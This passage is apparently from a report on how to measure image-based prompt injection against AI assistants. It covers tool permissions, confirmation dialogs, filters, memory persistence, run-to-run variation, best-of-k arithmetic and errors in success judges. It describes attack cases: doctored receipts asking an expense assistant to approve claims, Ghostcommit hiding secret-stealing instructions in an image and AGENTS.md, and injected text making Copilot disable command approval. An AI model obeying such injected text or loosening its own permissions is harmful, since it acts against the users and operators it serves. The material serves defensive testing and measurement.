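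### Tools and permissions

An injected instruction can only cause actions that the assistant's tools allow. If the expense assistant has no tool for approving claims, the doctored receipt can at most change what the assistant tells the employee. Removing a tool should therefore reduce the success rate to zero for goals that require it. None of the studies tested this by running the same images with and without a given tool.

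Removing one of the assistant's tools may not stop an attack. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed without direct terminal access, because the assistant could write the malicious command into the project's code and the developer would run it later.

Permissions limit what each tool may do. In Ghostcommit, for instance, an assistant that can't read the secrets file can't copy the secrets. Liu and colleagues gave both editors the widest permissions available and didn't repeat the runs with tighter ones, so their study doesn't show how tighter permissions would change the success rates.

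Software faults can also make permissions less effective than they look. Before version 2.3, Cursor let certain commands run even if the user's list of allowed commands was empty. In GitHub Copilot, an instruction hidden in a source file could make the assistant edit a settings file so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. Permissions are much safer if the assistant can't change them. For example, the expense assistant could use a database account that can read claims but not approve them.

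### Confirmation

How well a confirmation step works depends on the user as well as the software. In the invented receipt test, it stopped 18 of 24 calls, but the real figure would depend on how carefully employees read the question. Liu and colleagues switched confirmation off in both editors. They argue that developers often do the same to save time and that attacks can succeed even with confirmation on, but they give no success rate for that case.

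The design of the dialog matters as well. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* describes tests by the security company Wiz on six coding assistants. One of them, Windsurf, saved its changes to disk before the user saw the Accept and Reject buttons, so rejecting a change only undid what had already been saved. Ghostcommit raises a different problem, since the stolen secrets appear as an ordinary-looking code change that a developer could approve even after reading it carefully.

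To isolate the effect of a confirmation dialog, a tester would have to run the same attacks on real users with the dialog on and off, and count both the harmful actions they approve and the harmless ones they reject. None of the studies described here did this. The success rates for coding assistants that approve their own commands therefore don't measure how often an attack would get past an attentive employee.

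### Filters

Filters can act before the model reads an image, after it proposes an action, or when another program reviews the result. The AI reviewers in Ghostcommit, which belong to the last group, caught the plain-text attack but missed the split one. The researchers had both divided the instruction and moved part of it into an image, so testing a text file that pointed to a second text file would have helped separate the effects of the two changes.

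The table of results with the system prompt shows the effect of filters more clearly. In one of Chen and colleagues' protections, a second model extracted the text from the image and removed any injection it detected. This cut Gemini's injection success rate from 85% to 46%, and adding a warning about the image cut it to 16%. On all three models, marking the extracted text as untrusted without filtering it worked better than filtering it without a warning, so most of the benefit may have come from the warnings. The filter cleaned only the extracted text, and the model still received the original image with the injection in it.

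Image processing can also block some injections. Chen and colleagues halved the images' resolution and enlarged them again, which cut the injection success rate from 47% to 4% for GPT-5.5 but only to 57% for Gemini.

All these rates are for images that the attacker optimised without knowing about the filter, and the SnapGuard test showed how much less effective a filter can become once the attacker adapts to it. Anthropic's browser tests used an adaptive attacker, but the published rates are for the safeguards combined and do not show how much each one contributed.

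### Memory

Some harnesses load saved notes or settings into the model's input at the start of every session. In the OpenClaw test, the attacker aimed to change these files. Once the agent had overwritten one, the attacker's sentence became part of the system prompt in later sessions, where the model gives it more authority than a message from a stranger. The change stays until someone notices and removes it. Ghostcommit persists similarly, because the image and AGENTS.md stay in the project after the reviewers accept them.

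Chen and colleagues' 90% and 100% figures measure how often the agent changed the file, not how often a changed file later led to a harmful action. Only the single demonstration on the real agent covered that later step. To isolate the effect of memory, testers could run the same follow-up request with the original file and with the altered one.

Memory can also distort tests that aren't about memory. If testers send successive attacks to the same agent without restoring its files, an early success may make later ones easier, and the measured success rate will depend on the order of the attacks.

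## Why does the same image succeed on one run and fail on the next?

An image can succeed on one run and fail on the next because the model usually picks its words partly at random, and because conditions that testers rarely see, such as server load, change between runs. This variation also makes it hard to predict from an average success rate how often an attack will succeed over repeated attempts. If the average is 5% because every image has a 5% chance on each run, an image will almost certainly succeed within a hundred attempts. If it is 5% because a few images work every time and the rest never do, repeating the attack won't raise the rate.

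### Random choice of words

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. The temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. For a token with score z<sub>i</sub> at temperature T, the probability is

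p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the expense assistant has read the added line on the receipt, and its next token will begin either an answer to the employee or a tool call that approves the claim. If the answer's score is 3 points higher, the tool call has a probability of about 5% at temperature 1, 12% at 1.5 and 0.25% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest score, so the attack always fails. A lower temperature makes the outcome more predictable but not necessarily safer, because if the tool call scored slightly higher than the answer, the attack would succeed about half the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

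*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often random sampling changes a model's behaviour. Larsen tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful text requests, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (a seed sets the starting point for the random draws). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed between seeds for 13–24% of requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at that temperature matched the verdict from repeated runs 90.3% of the time.

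These were typed requests with no competing task, so the percentages don't apply to injected images, but the pattern may. Most of the instability came from borderline requests. For example, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. An injected line that is ambiguous to the model will probably succeed on some runs and fail on others, and one that it clearly detects as an attack will fail nearly every time.

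### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but two identical requests can still get different replies. Larsen found that 5–12% of requests changed label between runs at temperature 0, though some of these changes were the judge's errors.

The results differ because of rounding. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The errors in a real model are far smaller and usually have no effect. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model writes.

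The order of the sums changes mainly because servers process several customers' requests together, in batches of varying size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that traced most of the variation at temperature zero to batch size. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, its test model gave identical replies in 1,000 runs. The change added about 61.5% overhead, which another team later cut to about 34%.

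That drawback helps explain why, according to *LLM-42* (2026), operators largely confine deterministic inference to debugging and verification. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise states that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility. Whether an injection in a doctored receipt succeeds can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Rounding also shifts the probabilities themselves, so it may affect results at higher temperatures too, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests.

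Servers also store their calculations for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching, and it helps agents because they resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of caching on 80 simulated tasks, each with several turns and tool calls. The temperature was zero, the seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batching could affect the results.

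Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token. With caching, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B took a different path from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks. This rose to 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits, as many people do to run models on their own machines. At the software's default settings, two cached runs of the compressed model differed in 20.0–28.7% of tasks, depending on task order. Restoring the stored state made each run repeat exactly.

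A team that hosts its own model can get different results for the same image because of earlier requests. Running the command to clear the cache may not prevent this, since in the tested software it reported success but left the stored state in place. Commercial services may behave differently from the two open-source systems in the study.

Numerical differences may not change the average result. In a test with school mathematics problems, caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. If injections behave the same way, caching would affect which runs succeed more than how many succeed.

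### Agents that take a different path

A changed token matters more in an agent than in a chat. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, describes an agent as a loop in which the model writes output, the harness turns it into an action, and the action's result becomes part of the model's next input. An early difference therefore changes everything the model reads afterwards.

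On one run, the expense assistant might open the receipt at once and read the added line. On the next, it might take the total from the accompanying email and never open the image, so the attack would fail even though the model was no more resistant. Retries add further variation. If the model misspells a tool's name and the harness asks it to try again, an injection that had failed could still succeed.

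Small chances of divergence add up over a long task. The tasks in the caching experiment needed about ten model calls each, so if every call were equally likely to diverge, a chance of less than 5% per call would be enough to make 37.4% of the tasks take a different path. This kind of branching may also explain Sonnet 3.7's unstable results on VPI-Bench's email site.

### Live content

The same action can also return a different result. Hydari and Iqbal list databases, web pages, files, the clock and users' replies among the things that can change between runs, and note that fixing the random seed does not keep a web page the same. An advertisement containing an injected image may appear on one visit and not on the next. A page may also load too slowly, or its owner may have edited it.

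They recommend that testers use snapshots of pages or recorded tool results. VPI-Bench's imitation websites serve the same purpose, because the testers decide what each page contains. Tests on frozen pages measure how often the assistant obeys an image that reaches it, but not how often the live page would have delivered the image.

### Updates

Sampling and batching make results vary around a fairly stable success rate. An update to the model or the harness can change the rate itself, and the provider may not announce the update. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. It lets developers set a seed and returns a system fingerprint that helps them track changes on OpenAI's side, but testers still have to record changes to their own harness.

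A product name alone doesn't identify exactly which system was tested. CAISI discussed two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had the same name, though one resisted known attacks much better than the other. A test log that recorded only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would have mixed their results. Harness updates can matter just as much, as when Cursor changed which commands could run without permission in version 2.3.

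Running a fixed set of images repeatedly can reveal an update to the assistant. Suppose one image triggered the tool call in six of ten runs in March and in none of ten in April. If its true success rate were still 60%, ten failures would happen about once in 10,000 times (0.4<sup>10</sup>), so something has almost certainly changed. If the image had worked only once in March, ten failures in April would be weak evidence of a change, because an image with a 10% success rate fails all ten runs about 35% of the time. Images that used to work reliably are therefore best for detecting that an assistant has become more resistant, while new vulnerabilities are easiest to detect with images that used to fail reliably.

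### The chance of at least one success

Attackers can exploit variation between runs by trying again. Let p be the per-attempt rate, and assume that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

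k-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. It passes 50% at the 14th attempt and reaches 99% by the 100th.

The value of k depends as much on the situation as on the attacker's patience. Someone who doctors one receipt may get only one attempt. But if an employee uploads it again after an unclear answer, or the company's software processes every receipt twice, the attacker gets another attempt without doing anything more.

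### When images differ

The formula doesn't hold if p is an average over images with different success rates. Suppose 5% of images always work and the rest never do. The average rate is still 5%, but trying each image ten times also succeeds for only 5% of them, because an image that fails once fails every time.

| Set of images | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has a 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 99% |
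| One in five has a 25% chance, the rest none | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| One in twenty always works, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

*Share of images that succeed at least once, calculated for three invented sets.*

The correct method is to compute 1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup> for each image, where p<sub>i</sub> is that image's own success rate, and then average the results. Putting the average rate into the formula instead gives too high a figure, unless all the images have the same rate or k is 1.

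CAISI's test of repeated attacks shows the size of the error. It used five malicious tasks in AgentDojo, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a script from an unknown source, and tried each attack 25 times against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded in practically every case (the chance of 25 failures is 0.43<sup>25</sup>, less than one in a billion). Instead, the attack failed all 25 times in a fifth of cases and worked within the first few attempts in many others.

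The earlier Gray Swan benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit the same explanation. Given the 4.7% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The prediction was much further off at 100 attempts because the easy cases had already succeeded by then and mostly hard ones remained.

With images, such differences can also arise because some text is too small for the model to read. An injection written that small almost never works, however often the attacker sends it, whereas Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' refined pop-ups worked nearly every time on a small model. A test set that mixed the two would give results much like the last row of the table.

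### Predicting the rate for many attempts

Testers can seldom run every image a thousand times, so they may want to predict the success rate for many attempts from a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with text jailbreaks, using 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

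Estimating a separate rate for each request and applying the formula to each gave predictions that were wrong by 12.04 percentage points on average and nearly always too low. The errors come from requests with no successes in 100 attempts. The method gives them a rate of zero, but a request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

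Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fitted it to all the requests together. For a large number of attempts N, this gives a simple rule for moving from n measured attempts to N:

rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>

α comes from the fitted curve. If α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests on which no attempt has succeeded. This rule's average error was 1.66 points.

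In the same data, the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a trained attack model, but was ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. An organisation that runs two image attacks once each could likewise misjudge which is the greater threat.

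The rule has limits for images because each attempt in these tests used a new version of the attack as well as drawing a new reply. That is closer to an attacker sending many slightly different receipts than to one resending the same file. The fitted curve also applies only to the requests and models tested, so a company would have to fit its own.

### How the counting rule changes the ranking

Chouldechova and colleagues showed that an apparent property of a model can result from measuring success over many attempts instead of one. They sent 100 harmful text requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of temperature and related settings, and collected 49 replies per request under each combination. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

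Both results are correct because a higher temperature changed how the successes were spread across requests. Many requests that used to work fairly often became less likely to work, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate per reply. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose, because even a 2% chance per reply gives a 63% chance over 49. A tester who measured only the single-reply rate would therefore miss an effect that matters to an attacker with 49 tries.

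An earlier comparison reported an 89% success rate for its own method, which changes the model's sampling settings, and 31% for the text jailbreak GCG. But it counted the best of 392 replies to each request for its own method and only one reply for GCG. With 392 replies, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a separate study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a best-of-k rate for a new attack should show that the attack beats k repetitions of the ordinary request.

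The same applies to attacks on images. Chen and colleagues' 47% on Opus 4.7 should be compared with the standard line's success rate over as many attempts as their search allowed, but they report that line's rate for only one attempt.

CAISI, Feng and colleagues, and Chouldechova and colleagues all tested text. The same arithmetic applies to images, but success rates may vary more or less from one image to the next than they do for text, and only repeated runs on images can measure that variation.

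### Repeated and single runs on public assistants

Two tests of widely used assistants show what repetition adds. Both used hidden text, so their rates say nothing about images.

*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions hidden in 100 computer science papers that ChatGPT and Gemini were asked to review. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. The team uploaded the papers through the ordinary web interfaces, as a reviewer would (Torrielli, 2025, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*). Success rates varied widely between instructions. On ChatGPT, an instruction to write a positive review worked 92.88% of the time, while one to write a negative review worked 52.75% of the time.

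The team later published a larger version in the journal *Scientometrics*. According to Search Engine Journal, the team repeated each test five times and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, refuse the task or send the reviewer to an outside website each worked more than 98% of the time on both assistants.

At that rate, the five runs must nearly always have agreed. Fewer than 2% of runs failed, so even if every failure fell in a different group of five, fewer than 10% of groups contained one. Agreement is less certain for a fourth instruction, which told the assistant to insert a hidden watermark and worked 88.17% of the time on Gemini. The failures could all have come from about 12% of groups that failed every time, or from as many as 59% of groups that failed once each. Reporting how often all five runs agreed would settle the question.

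The two versions also report different results. In the preprint, the instruction to refuse the task worked on ChatGPT 80.25% of the time. The assistants may have changed between the two rounds of testing, or the researchers may have changed the instructions or the scoring. A company comparing its own results from different months would have the same uncertainty unless it had re-run the old files on the new version of the assistant.

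Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a smaller test from June 2026. The testers built a review page for an invented pair of earbuds and hid a line in it asking AI assistants to praise the product and add a code. They gave each of twelve assistants a link to its own copy and asked about the earbuds. From server logs, they found that nine assistants loaded the page. Of these, only Mistral's followed the hidden instruction, while Claude, Grok and Kimi told the user about it.

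Eleven of the assistants had a single run. Mistral's result shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The other results show even less, since an assistant that obeys 95% of the time would still resist a single run one time in twenty. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI never loaded the page, so their runs did not test resistance, and another attempt might have gone differently. Perplexity had two runs by accident and did not obey in either. By the same one-in-twenty threshold, the rate at which it obeys could still be as high as 78%.

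## Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

A judge labels each run a success or a failure, and changing the judge can change the reported success rate as much as changing the model being tested. When successful attacks are rare, most of the successes an automatic judge counts may be false positives.

### Three kinds of judge

A deterministic check is a program that looks for a fixed action or string. In the invented receipt test, it would search the logs for a tool call containing the made-up code, or look for the code in the claim's notes field. Finding the code would show that the assistant acted on the receipt's added line, because no assistant would write that code without having read the line. If the goal were instead to get the claim approved, the check couldn't distinguish an assistant that obeyed the line from one that would have approved the claim anyway, unless the team also ran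 the receipt without the line.

Code is much less reliable at deciding what a reply means. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, keyword matching counted far more successful jailbreaks than the stricter judge did, but it can also undercount them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak with a 0% success rate on every model according to string matching, while a judge built by Mei and colleagues put the rate as high as 43% on GPT models.

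A human reader can decide questions of meaning, such as whether a paraphrase gives the attacker what he wanted or whether the reply would mislead the employee. The reader needs the log as well as the reply, since an assistant can act without mentioning it. Readers also need a written definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that without a precise one, nobody can meaningfully say how accurate a judge is.

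A model given a rubric reads the same material as a human judge and applies it to thousands of runs. For VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues gave three models the malicious task, the user's task and the log of the agent's actions. The models' majority vote matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempted tasks and 95% for completed ones.

| Judge | Can settle | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Whether a call, string or change of state occurred | Misreads quotation and paraphrase |
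| Human reader | What a reply means, and whether an action met the goal | Slow, and dependent on a clear criterion |
| Model with a rubric | The same questions, for many runs | Makes errors at a rate that testers must measure |

Testers can combine code checks with a model judge. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always concealment. Every score had to exceed 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the code and 2 used only the model. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so a different threshold might change their success rates.

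### How often judges are wrong

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automatic judges with the majority vote of human readers on 596 replies from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the successes it counted were false, so it overcounted successes by about 17%. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. Using the worst one would have given a success rate about one fifteenth of the true one.

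Gao recommends correcting the success rate for the share of counted successes that are false. This would fix the classifier's main error but make the chat models' rates less accurate, because it removes false successes without adding the missed ones.

Judges are more accurate when the criterion is narrow. *PISmith* (2026), which describes an automated prompt injection attacker, used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether a reply fulfilled the injected task. Two people labelled 200 of the replies without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with each other every time. The model agreed with them on 196. It accepted the other four, which they considered partial or ambiguous fulfilments.

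The paper concludes that the judge's false positive rate is at most 2%, but it divides the judge's four errors by all 200 replies instead of only those where the attack failed. If the attack failed in half the replies, the upper limit would be 4%.

A judge's error rates also depend on the replies it judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy varied considerably with the attack and the model attacked. An error rate measured on ordinary replies may therefore not hold for the unusual replies that attacks produce.

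### From the judge's errors to the reported rate

If a is the true success rate, the judge counts the share TPR of the real successes and the share FPR of the failures. The expected rate is therefore

observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed 50% of the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each, but the observed success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures determine the judge's TPR and FPR for each system.

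| | One system | The other system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 76% |
| FPR | 30% | 16% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed success rate | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |

The judge is more lenient with one system's replies than with the other's, and its overall accuracy doesn't show the difference. Something similar can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the ranking.

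False positives have a much larger effect when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack on the expense assistant succeeds in 2% of runs, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The observed rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7%

which is more than three times the true rate. Almost three quarters of the counted successes (4.9 of the 6.7 points) are false. If a better assistant had a true rate of 0.5%, the same judge would report 5.4%, so a fourfold improvement would look like a reduction of about a fifth. The judge would report 5% even for an assistant that never obeyed an injection.

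With this TPR and FPR, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. Newer assistants mostly have true rates below one third, at least for single attempts, so false positives are usually the greater concern.

Cao and colleagues' 95% accuracy could in principle hide the same problem. But their judges counted no completed attacks in 180 runs of Sonnet 3.5 on the imitation BBC site, so the judges' false positive rate there was probably below 2%.

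### Correcting the rate with hand-labelled runs

The formula can be solved for the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Testers estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of runs and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts.

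The estimates of the judge's error rates are also uncertain, and Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for this. Suppose the company's team runs 2,000 attempts and the judge counts 134 successes (6.7%). The team also labels 100 real successes and 100 real failures by hand, and finds that the judge classified 90 of the successes and 95 of the failures correctly. The corrected rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 6%. With 1,000 labelled failures instead of 100, it would still run from 0 to about 4%. Labelling more successes would barely narrow it, because at a low true rate nearly all the uncertainty comes from the FPR estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample to find out which kind of label is more useful.

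When successes are rare, it is often more efficient for people to read every run the judge counted as a success. In the example, they would read 134 runs and confirm about 36 real successes, a rate of 1.8%. The team would still need to estimate how many successes the judge missed among the other 1,866 runs. If it read 200 of these at random and found no successes, up to about 1.5% of the 1,866 could still be successes, so the true rate could be as high as about 3.2%.

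### When the correction is unstable

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When the true success rate is low, an error of one percentage point in the estimated FPR shifts the corrected rate by about 1.2 points if J is 0.85, but by about ten points if J is 0.1.

Some model judges are that weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested model judges on answers to exam questions. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 on biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. Its J was 0.382 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

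The correction can also give a negative success rate, which is impossible. If the judge in the receipt example counted successes in only 4% of runs, the corrected rate would be −1.2%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but a negative result may mean that the FPR estimate is too high for these runs.

It is also risky to estimate the judge's error rates on one assistant and apply them to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of successes differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether the attack succeeded. Fiedler examined cases where the errors also depend on the model. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the correct answer.

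Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems show how large this error can be. The second system's true rate is 50%, and its uncorrected rate is 46%. Correcting the 46% with the first system's TPR and FPR gives (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%, which is further from the true rate. J is 0.6 for both systems, so comparing J alone would not have revealed the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and treats a similar J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. A team comparing two assistants should therefore label runs from both and compare TPR and FPR separately.

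### Disturbed replies and injected content

Even an error-free judge gives a misleading success rate if its criterion doesn't match the attacker's goal. In VisInject, Liu and Lao measured how much the criterion matters for images with altered pixels. They chose seven target phrases, such as an instruction to visit a web address, and hid the attack in seven ordinary pictures, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a 0–255 scale. Four small open models then answered harmless questions about the clean and altered versions, producing 6,615 pairs of replies.

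A model judge scored each pair of replies on two axes. Influence measures how far the reply to the altered image departs from the reply to the clean one. Precise Injection measures whether the reply to the altered image contains the attacker's content when the reply to the clean one does not. A simple program also compared the wording.

| Criterion | Pairs | Share of 6,615 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording less than 85% similar (program) | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
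| Reply changed substantially or completely (judge) | about 3,080 | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the target phrase | 50 | 0.756% |
| The phrase or a close equivalent | 19 | 0.287% |
| The phrase itself, verbatim or nearly so | 2 | 0.030% |

The rate is about 90 times lower by the loosest measure of injection than by the program's measure of disturbance, and about 60 times lower than by the judge's measure. Even the loosest measure is generous, because it counts replies that described a photo of a cat or a pop group as a collage of text with words such as "PRESIDENT", when the target phrase was a claim about a rigged election. The next criterion counted a reply that mentioned an account number when the attacker wanted a request for a card number. The two replies that contained the target phrase itself both came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and included the web address.

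The program's 66.4% disturbance rate is a poor measure of attack success because one model, BLIP-2, never changed its reply, and nearly every reply from the other three fell below the similarity threshold. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the program counted every pair as disturbed, while the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2% of them.

The injection success rates are low enough for the judge's false positives to matter. A false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 33 false successes, equal to two thirds of the 50 successes in the table. Liu and Lao believe their judge undercounts, because it missed two borderline cases in a comparison with a "human labeller". But that labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the comparison shows that the two models largely agree but doesn't measure their accuracy.

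Checking whether the reply contains the attacker's content works for attacks that try to make the assistant say something, and it is a more direct test than the similarity score Ding and colleagues used for CoTTA. But it can't show whether the assistant took an action, and it wrongly counts a success when the assistant quotes the text for a reason other than obeying it.

### Rules for unclear cases

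Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a receipt's total, and the assistant replies that the receipt contains an instruction to approve the claim, which it has ignored. A string check would count the attack as a success because the reply contains the injected words. If the attacker wanted the claim approved, the attack failed. If the attacker only wanted the employee to see the words, a person or a model has to judge whether the assistant presented them as its own statement or as a quotation.

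An assistant can also warn the employee and approve the claim anyway. Under Cao and colleagues' definitions, this would count as a completed attack, because they reserve their "attack recognition" label for agents that recognise the injection and don't act. In most of the competition's scenarios, the same attack would probably count as a failure because the reply didn't conceal it. This rule has a large effect on the results for robust models such as Opus 4.5, whose replies usually failed the criteria even when it took the harmful action. Both rules are reasonable, because an approved claim has already caused harm, but the warning makes it more likely that the employee will reverse it in time.

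If the assistant approves the claim, then notices the injection and withdraws the approval, the final database would look normal, but the log would still show the call. The judge should use the log to decide whether the attack succeeded, because another program may have paid the claim before the approval was withdrawn, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The judge should still record the reversal separately, because it limits the damage.

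| What the assistant does | Harmful call in the log | Harm remains at the end | Employee warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the line and ignores it | No | No | Yes |
| Warns about the line and approves the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves the claim, then withdraws the approval | Yes | Not in the database | Depends on the reply |
| Approves the claim and says nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

Testers who record these columns separately can calculate the success rate under either rule without running the test again.

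The success criterion also needs a rule for partial actions. *AgentArmor* (2025), which describes a defence for AI agents, has its model judge label each attack as failed, half completed, carried out with wrong parameters, or fully successful. The two middle labels can cover very different harms. Cao and colleagues' example of partial execution is an agent that uploads a file but does not delete it as instructed. If the file is confidential, the upload alone causes most of the harm. An approval call with a wrong claim number might do nothing, or might approve someone else's claim. The criterion should therefore state in advance which step causes the harm, and count a run as a success once the assistant has taken that step.

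## How can an organisation test its own assistants?

An organisation can test its assistants by sending them copies of its own documents, each altered to request a harmless action, and counting how often they take it. Most of the effort goes into making the counts interpretable, because an attack can fail when the assistant resists it, when the model can't read the added request, or when the image never reaches the model.

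An invented company has two assistants. The company built one, the expense assistant from the earlier examples, on a commercial model, and it fills in claim forms. The other is an office assistant bought from a supplier. Employees use it for many kinds of documents, including receipts and invoices, and it fills in a register of purchases. The company wants to know how often a line added to a document would change what the assistants enter.

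### What the official guidance covers

The most detailed official procedure is OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, which describes nine steps for testing prompt injection, from collecting attacks to re-running them. None of the steps mentions images. The nearest examples are text extracted from a user's PDF and white-on-white text in a support ticket. OWASP lists an instruction embedded in an image as a risk, but none of the 32 tests in its *AI Testing Guide* is named for it.

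In the US, CAISI's work on hijacked agents explains how to build and repeat such tests, again without mentioning images. In January 2026 it released a draft guide for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including those that only deploy them. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, and guidelines for other types of evaluation should follow (CAISI, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). That month CAISI (2026) also asked the public for ways to measure the security of AI agents, so it was still collecting practices.

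NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and tests of agents from its best practices for automated evaluation. In August, NIST published a draft method for building one's own evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says the method has four stages and can be adapted to many systems, including agents and models that process more than text.

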